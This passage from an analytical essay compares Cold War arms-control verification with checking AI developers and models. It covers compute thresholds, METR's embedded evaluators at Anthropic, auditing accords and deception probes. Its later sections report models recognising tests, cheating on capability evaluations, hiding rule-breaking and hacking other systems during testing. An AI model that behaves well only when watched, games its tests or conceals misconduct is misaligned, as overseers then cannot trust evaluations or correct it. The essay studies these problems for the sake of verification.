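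The record is short, however, with only four strong regimes: INF, START I, New START and the Iran deal. Even if each had a 50 percent chance of failing, all four would succeed one time in sixteen. Governments also learn of a failure only if someone exposes it, as a defector exposed the Soviet biological weapons program. Calling a regime strong is also somewhat circular. The system that failed in Iraq had looked adequate until it failed, after which governments strengthened it and everyone agreed that the old one had been weak. An AI regime would be new and might well have a similar failure ahead of it.

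In Baker's cases, inspectors could usually detect cheating, but we can learn less from them about whether an agreement lasts. The United States left the Iran deal while inspectors were still reporting that Iran kept to its main limits, and New START's inspections ended over the war in Ukraine. Since 2023, the United States has also bombed sites that international inspectors had visited, and a host considering inspection now has to weigh that.

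Baker wanted governments to prepare by developing ways to check chips without exposing secrets, and by starting an incomplete system early so they could close its gaps quickly once the political will appeared. This work has begun, but mostly outside governments. In May 2026 more than a hundred researchers and engineers attended the *AViD Workshop 2026* on the technical foundations for producing evidence about how developers train and use AI. In July over 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to slow automated AI research through international coordination, according to the Institute for Progress, an American think tank (IFP 2026). IFP recommends using the new dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

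Preparing to verify an agreement can take years. The treaty that the seismologists' work in Kazakhstan supported came into force more than four years after they set up their first station. The delay did little harm to their work because the physics of explosions stayed the same, but a method for checking AI training runs could be out of date before two governments had finished testing it.

### Civilian uses and shrinking runs

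Vaynman and Volpe use two factors to explain why some technologies are easier to control than others. The first is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses, because inspectors need more access to detect cheating when the two are hard to distinguish. The second is how deeply the technology is integrated into the rest of the economy and the armed forces, because deeper integration exposes more unrelated secrets to inspectors. Both factors make missiles in silos easy to control and biotechnology hard, as the laboratory visits of the 1990s showed for biotechnology.

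War on the Rocks places computing clusters somewhere between the two. Their size and power use make them easy to find, but the same chips may have commercial, scientific, intelligence and military uses. The declaration rule avoids part of this problem by covering every large run whatever its purpose, so inspectors need not decide whether a model is a weapon. But Coe and Vaynman's trade-off would apply even if nobody cheated, because inspectors who count chips and check how a cluster is connected could learn where national security work takes place and how quickly the country could mobilise its computers in a crisis.

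Compute also becomes a worse measure as methods improve. Suppose the compute needed to reach a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. A model that first took 290,000 chips and 405 megawatts would take 32,000 chips and 45 megawatts after two years, and about 3,600 chips and 5 megawatts after four. A developer could then build the model that the rule was meant to reveal while staying well under the threshold and keeping to the agreement.

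The parties could lower the compute threshold every year, but each cut would cover more companies and smaller sites, eventually including training runs that satellites could not see. They could also leave the threshold alone, reasoning that the most capable model of the day is the one that matters and will presumably still need the most compute. This makes sense if the fear is a sudden leap ahead by one side, but not if the fear is that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, since such a model stays just as dangerous when it takes less compute to train.

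A developer can also train its model on the answers of a stronger one, which may require a much smaller training run. Declared runs in one country can therefore contribute to undeclared progress in the other. The United States has accused China of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from American systems, and China has responded by accusing the United States of seeking a monopoly.

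### Copies and owners

Once soldiers cut up an SS-20 missile launcher, it was gone. A trained model is a file that its owner can copy to another country in a few hours, so nobody could verify that a government had deleted its last copy. Most of China's leading developers publish their best models for anyone to download, according to 80,000 Hours, so counting models would be pointless for much of the industry.

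This objection is strong against a treaty that bans a particular model but weaker against one that requires notice of large training runs, because states would give notice before the model file exists. Copies also need chips to run on. A million copies running at once are more dangerous than one copy on a laptop, and a register of chips would give some idea of how many copies a country could run. Theft would still undo part of the agreement, because a state that honestly declared a run would also be telling its rival when there would be a model to steal.

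Companies own most of the chips and models, so a government can keep a promise to report incidents or training runs only if its companies tell it about them. Li and Hedlin point out in *美中AI安全沟通渠道须具备什么要素* ("What the US–China channel on AI safety needs") that leading AI companies in both countries do not currently supply the information the incident channel would need. No US federal law expressly requires an AI company to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. Some states have passed such laws, but bills in Congress have stalled. The voluntary accord that Trump signed with AI companies in September commits them to find and fix safety problems but sets no deadline for telling a regulator.

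The two governments could therefore exchange sincere reports that were wrong. If Shevardnadze's excuse was true, he gave such reports about the Krasnoyarsk radar for years. In September 2026 an account linked to Chinese state media said the two countries could have substantive discussions only after the United States showed that its safety rules bind its own companies. This demand may be a way to delay talks, much as arguments about which step should come first held up nuclear diplomacy in 1946. But it also makes practical sense, because a government that cannot inspect its own companies has nothing reliable to show a foreign inspector.

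Cold War governments only occasionally had to deal with private owners. One case was the rocket-motor plant in Magna, Utah, where the company eventually cooperated with the Soviet inspectors stationed there. But that plant belonged to a defence contractor with one main customer, whereas an AI company has millions of customers, and its competitors would pay well to see its methods. The Russian visits to Pfizer in 1994 may be a closer precedent, and Pfizer agreed to those only after the US vice president stepped in.

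### When the lead is the prize

Under the INF Treaty, a few hidden missiles would have made little difference to two countries with more than 10,000 strategic warheads each. Some people expect a lead in AI to matter far more. If the first country to build a sufficiently capable system could use it to pull permanently ahead, a single undetected training run might decide which country stays ahead.

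In the model of a government deciding whether to sign a missile treaty, undetected cheating meant a loss of 6, and with inspections that caught 90% of cheating, the government would sign only if it put the chance of the other side's good faith above one in three. Suppose undetected cheating on an AI treaty meant a loss of 60, with everything else unchanged. With the same inspections, the average loss from cheating would be 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 60, or 6.9, and the government would need to put the chance of good faith above about 70%. To bring that back to one in three, inspections would have to catch more than 99% of cheating.

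Trust and verification would both have to be better than they were in 1987. Even then, both governments would have to want an agreement. War on the Rocks notes that a country that expects a lasting advantage from being first has little reason to warn its rival, though a rival that is behind would welcome the warning.

Sacks evidently holds a similar view. In June he said that the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China", and that "every month counts" (Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*). The evidence so far suggests that leads do not last. 80,000 Hours estimates that China's best models score about as well as American ones did six and a half months earlier, although China has a sixteenth of the computing power. A gap that stays at about half a year despite that difference looks more like a head start than a monopoly, and both countries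 could gain from advance notice of large training runs.

That may change if AI systems take over much of the work of improving AI. A government with a six-month lead might then expect it to grow, and that expectation alone, even if mistaken, could keep the government from signing, however good the inspections were. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Straits Times, thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead has so far had the opposite effect and given him more room to approve talks. Chan also thinks an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

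## Checking AI developers and AI systems

Outsiders already check American AI companies without a treaty, mostly on terms the companies set. They have to check both the developer, which may not keep its safety promises, and the model, which may behave differently when it recognises a test.

### Six evaluators at Anthropic

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, called on the AI industry to slow down and committed his company to letting outside evaluators work inside it. OpenAI soon pledged to match the commitment. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Six METR employees now have company computers, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Infobae's *Anthropic concede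 a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague. The exceptions are customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks of the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies.

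Anthropic can't veto what the METR team publishes. It can make METR black out information in narrow categories fixed beforehand, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought much more control over what reviewers could publish, according to *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story published by NDTV. Anthropic's other evaluators have fewer rights. SecureBio, which is reviewing the company's assessment of chemical and biological risks, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

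The American inspectors at Votkinsk never entered the plant and saw far less than METR's team does. But they had a treaty right to be there, and Soviet inspectors had the same right at Magna, so Moscow could not have expelled the Americans without risking its own post. If Anthropic sent METR's team home, it would lose some credibility but no access to anyone else's secrets. OpenAI's pledge hardly changes this, because neither company learns about the other from the evaluators.

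Anthropic prefers a comparison with banking, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks, but concedes that the parallel is imperfect. Anthropic chose METR, whereas a bank does not choose its examiners and cannot ask them to leave.

### Auditors with and without legal powers

The White House accord of 29 September is less demanding. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists four layers of control: monitoring inside the company, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives the reports. The accord also calls on companies to stop their models from hacking into other people's systems, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta disclosed that this had happened during testing.

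The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it names no common auditor and prescribes no single testing method, so two companies could both comply even if their auditors asked entirely different questions. Illinois's audit law has an advantage over both the accord and Anthropic's arrangement because a company can't withdraw from a statute when the audit becomes inconvenient.

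China gives its regulators rights that no evaluator has under the American accord. Under interim measures in force since August 2023, companies whose public AI services could influence opinion must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. Regulators may inspect companies, which must then explain their training data and how their algorithms work. If a company refuses to correct a fault, regulators can suspend the service. But the measures mainly cover the content that services give the public, and they exempt models that a company does not offer to the public. Foreign governments also have to rely on the regulators' account of the results.

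| Arrangement | Who checks | What they examine | Who can end it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| INF portal monitoring | The other government | Large loads leaving one factory | Either government, at the cost of its own post |
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | Six METR employees | Most of what the company's risk assessors see | Anthropic |
| White House accord | An auditor each company engages | Whether the company's controls work | The company |
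| China's 2023 measures | State regulators | AI services offered to the public | The state |

The exemption for unreleased models matters because much of the concern about AI development is now about models that companies use internally.

### What the outsiders have reported

METR explained in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* that it had no formal arrangements with developers, only informal pilots. Its terms have since improved in steps. When it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. For Claude Opus 5.5 in September, METR (2026) had access to the model for ten business days, and Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary. On 22 October METR published the results of a three-week exercise at OpenAI. One METR employee and one from Redwood Research,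 another AI safety group, tested OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

The most revealing work so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, which examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The evaluators spent eleven weeks with internal data and interviewed staff. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), they attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty. METR's estimate was higher than one Anthropic had published, because METR included models the company had not released.

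Anthropic used its right to redact, removing most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He said in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that details of the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

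Two weeks earlier, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had written *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review. Anthropic made no redactions, even though these terms gave it more power over publication. The reviewers had seen only its internal risk report, so they had less confidential information to reveal. The evaluators with deeper access learned more but could publish a smaller share of what they learned.

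Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between transparency and security arises here when the findings are published, rather than during the inspection. INF inspectors could record everything they counted because only the two governments received the report. METR can't publish everything it learns because its readers include Anthropic's competitors. The public therefore has to trust its judgment, as members of the Security Council had to trust Blix's inspectors in Iraq.

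METR lives on donations and takes no payment from the companies, but it does receive access and computing credits from them, according to an Associated Press story in NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. An evaluator that depends on invitations also has a motive to be agreeable. METR acknowledges in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that the need for good relations with companies affected its pilot. For example, it let companies leave the exercise silently and set a fairly high bar for contesting their redactions.

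On the other hand, METR has publicly contradicted Anthropic at least twice. In May, METR (2026) concluded that one of the company's risk reports did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also said that the public version of Anthropic's report understated the acceleration. These criticisms are better evidence of METR's independence than favourable reviews, which a compliant evaluator would also have written.

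No penalty follows from such a finding. McCandlish said Anthropic would soon publish its own account of its compliance with its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets its safety thresholds. Critics say the company weakened that policy in 2026. According to the commentary *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic no longer promises to hold back a potentially unsafe model if another company has released one first. In the 1930s, the British measured an Italian cruiser and found it overweight, but nothing came of it. An evaluator's finding may also lead to nothing unless a regulator, a board or the public acts on it.

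It is too early to judge the embedded team. McCandlish said that the November assessment began well before Amodei's commitment and was separate from it, and METR's list of publications up to 5 November contains nothing clearly from the embedded team. OpenAI has let outsiders test its monitoring, but that exercise lasted three weeks and the testers were not embedded.

Anthropic's invitation is some evidence of good faith, since a company hiding a scandal would be less likely to invite outsiders in. But Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it a reason to look well supervised. A company or government that behaves well only while inspectors are present would also risk little by admitting them.

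### When the model recognises a test

Cold War inspectors worried that the host might hide a missile or swap it for another, but they did not have to worry that measuring a missile would change it. The second stage of an SS-20 was 2.87 metres long whether or not anyone was inspecting it. A language model, however, can recognize from clues that a situation is artificial, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and it may then behave differently.

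In 2025 Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deceptive behaviour, worked with OpenAI to look for evaluation awareness in the reasoning that models write before they answer. During one experimental training run, the share of test cases in which the model's reasoning mentioned a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. The researchers also trained models to avoid covert actions, such as breaking a rule and hiding it. This training cut the rate of such actions in OpenAI's o3 model from 13% to 0.4%. However, models misbehaved less when they thought they were being tested, so the researchers could not rule out that some of the improvement came from the models recognising the tests.

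That year Anthropic also found that its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model showed signs of suspecting a test in about 13% of automated scenarios, according to the Greek news site LiFO. Models that suspect a test tend to follow their rules more strictly, so a developer that ignores this will overestimate how well its model behaves in ordinary use.

These percentages cover only what a model writes down, so a lower figure may not mean less awareness. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, Apollo reported in 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol was far less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.5, to write that it was in a test. The model may have been worse at recognising tests, or it may have recognised them without writing that down. METR's evaluators observed substantial awareness of the situation in the same model, along with reasoning about the test environment, which favours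 the second explanation.

Evaluation awareness is the hardest case for the learning model, because a badly disposed AI system that recognised every test and behaved well in it would never fail one. Krass's student supervisors had the same problem with the worker they had watched, but they knew which worker that was. An evaluator often can't tell which tests the AI system recognised.

### Eleven hours or 270

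Tests of ability have a related problem. METR measures a model by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June 2026 and detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same tools. It defined cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods the task forbade. The estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how the evaluators scored those attempts.

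| How METR scored the cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, and METR considered none of them robust. Excluding the cheated attempts left no data for several of the longest tasks, which matter most for a capable model.

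This resembles the dispute over the range of the 9M729 missile, but METR published all three figures, explained its rule, and had no stake in whether the number was high or low. It could therefore report its uncertainty openly, which neither government did in 2018. METR still had to decide whether the model was dangerous. It judged from other test scores and the general trend in AI progress that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research. That judgment may well be right, but the other test scores came from OpenAI, the company whose model METR was checking.

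A test of a model's ability is easier to interpret when the model succeeds honestly than when it fails. A missile that flies 1,200 kilometres has a range of at least 1,200 kilometres, and a model that finishes a week-long task without cheating can do week-long tasks. A short flight or a failed task is much weaker evidence of a limit. Russia could have flown a missile on half-empty tanks, and a model might fail because nobody found the right way to instruct it or because it did not try its hardest.

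METR was reassured that OpenAI had noticed and reported the model's cheating and concealment of misconduct, because a company that catches crude faults would probably catch worse ones. It would worry more if the next model showed far fewer faults, since the model might have learned to avoid detection. This resembles the reasoning of the American officials who took a lack of Soviet missiles as a sign that many were coming. METR has a better reason, because training can produce either a model that misbehaves less or one that is merely caught less often. But some evidence has to count as good news, or the argument becomes as impossible to disprove as the view of the analysts Krass described.

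METR proposes looking at more than a model's answers. It says ordinary tests before release can't show whether a model has become better behaved or only harder to catch misbehaving, because that takes deep access to the developer's internal systems.

### Measuring the model itself

Where arms inspectors used a tape measure, AI evaluators can read the reasoning a model writes down. METR credits OpenAI for not penalising models for what this reasoning contains, since a penalty could teach them to write something more acceptable. To rely on the reasoning, an evaluator has to know that the developer kept to this rule throughout training, which only the training records can show. Checking the model therefore depends on checking the developer, and six people with access to internal records can check the developer better than a tester who has used the finished product for ten days.

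Researchers can also look at the numbers inside a model while it works. In 2025 a group at Apollo trained a probe, a simple statistical test that looks for a pattern in these numbers, to recognise deception in an open model made by Meta. When set to raise a false alarm on 1% of ordinary conversations, the probe caught between 95% and 99% of the deceptive answers in their tests. The group still thought it too weak to be a robust defence.

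Suppose a model gives a million answers, of which 100 are deceptive. A probe with these error rates would catch at least 95 of them, but it would raise about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real. A probe as accurate as New START's neutron test, which wrongly fails about three harmless objects in 100,000, would raise only about 30 false alarms, so most alarms would be real.

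The neutron test also rests on firmer knowledge. Plutonium emits neutrons whoever owns it, whereas a probe relies on a pattern researchers found in examples of deception they had mostly staged. That pattern may not appear when a different model deceives for its own reasons. Evaluators also have no equivalent of the reference warhead, which would be a model that everyone knows has bad intentions.

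In a more direct experiment, Anthropic researchers found internal signals in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that seemed to represent a suspicion that a scenario was artificial. When they weakened these signals, the model misbehaved more in some tests, which suggests that recognising tests had made it look somewhat better behaved than it was. The method can't yet show how the model would behave without any suspicion, because the researchers may have found only some of the signals, and weakening them may have changed other things.

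Examining a model's internals can currently expose some faults but cannot confirm that it has none. It is more like counting SS-20 sheds in satellite photographs than opening a missile canister at Votkinsk.

### What submission to a test shows

The comparison between states and AI systems fails most clearly on consent. A government chooses whether to admit inspectors, and admitting them has disadvantages for it, so Gorbachev's acceptance was evidence about his intentions before any inspector arrived. An AI model's developer decides who tests it and when, so only the developer's consent might be informative. A model with bad aims goes through the same tests as one with good aims, so the fact that it was tested is not evidence about its intentions.

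The difference also helps evaluators. They can run the same model thousands of times from the same starting point, with no memory of earlier tests, which nobody can do with a government. If the developer is honest about which version is on sale, they can also be sure it is the version they tested. A finished model stays the same until someone trains it further, while a government's leaders may change.

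A long record of tests can therefore still be evidence, if the tests are varied and hard to recognise. Suppose an evaluator thinks that a model is equally likely to be sound or unsound. A sound model passes every test. An unsound model recognises a share *r* of the tests and behaves well in those, and in the rest it misbehaves visibly one time in five. Its chance of passing a single test is then

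q = r + 0.8(1 − r)

and the evaluator's belief that the model is sound after *n* clean tests is 1/(1 + qⁿ).

| Share of tests an unsound model recognises | Belief after 20 clean tests | Belief after 100 clean tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 0.97 | Over 0.99 |
| 50% | 0.89 | Over 0.99 |
| 90% | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A hundred clean results should considerably raise the evaluator's confidence that a model is sound, even if an unsound model would recognise nine tests in ten. Making tests harder to recognise helps more than running many more of them. Twenty tests that the model recognises half the time give slightly more evidence than a hundred that it recognises nine times in ten.

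The calculation assumes that a model's chance of recognising one test doesn't depend on whether it recognised the others. If all the tests share some telltale feature, a model that recognises one may recognise them all. Suppose there is one chance in five that an unsound model would recognise every test these evaluators can build. Then no number of clean results could raise their belief that the model is sound above 0.83. INF inspectors faced the same kind of limit. Evaluators can raise theirs by using tests that different groups have built separately, and by examining records of the model's real work, where there is no test to recognise.

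The embedded evaluators may not have long to build a record on any one model. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, and a record built on one of them applies only partly to the next. How much carries over depends on what the developer changed. The evaluators are better placed to find this out than anyone else outside the company, but the architecture may be among the things that changed, and it is one of the few subjects Anthropic normally keeps from them.
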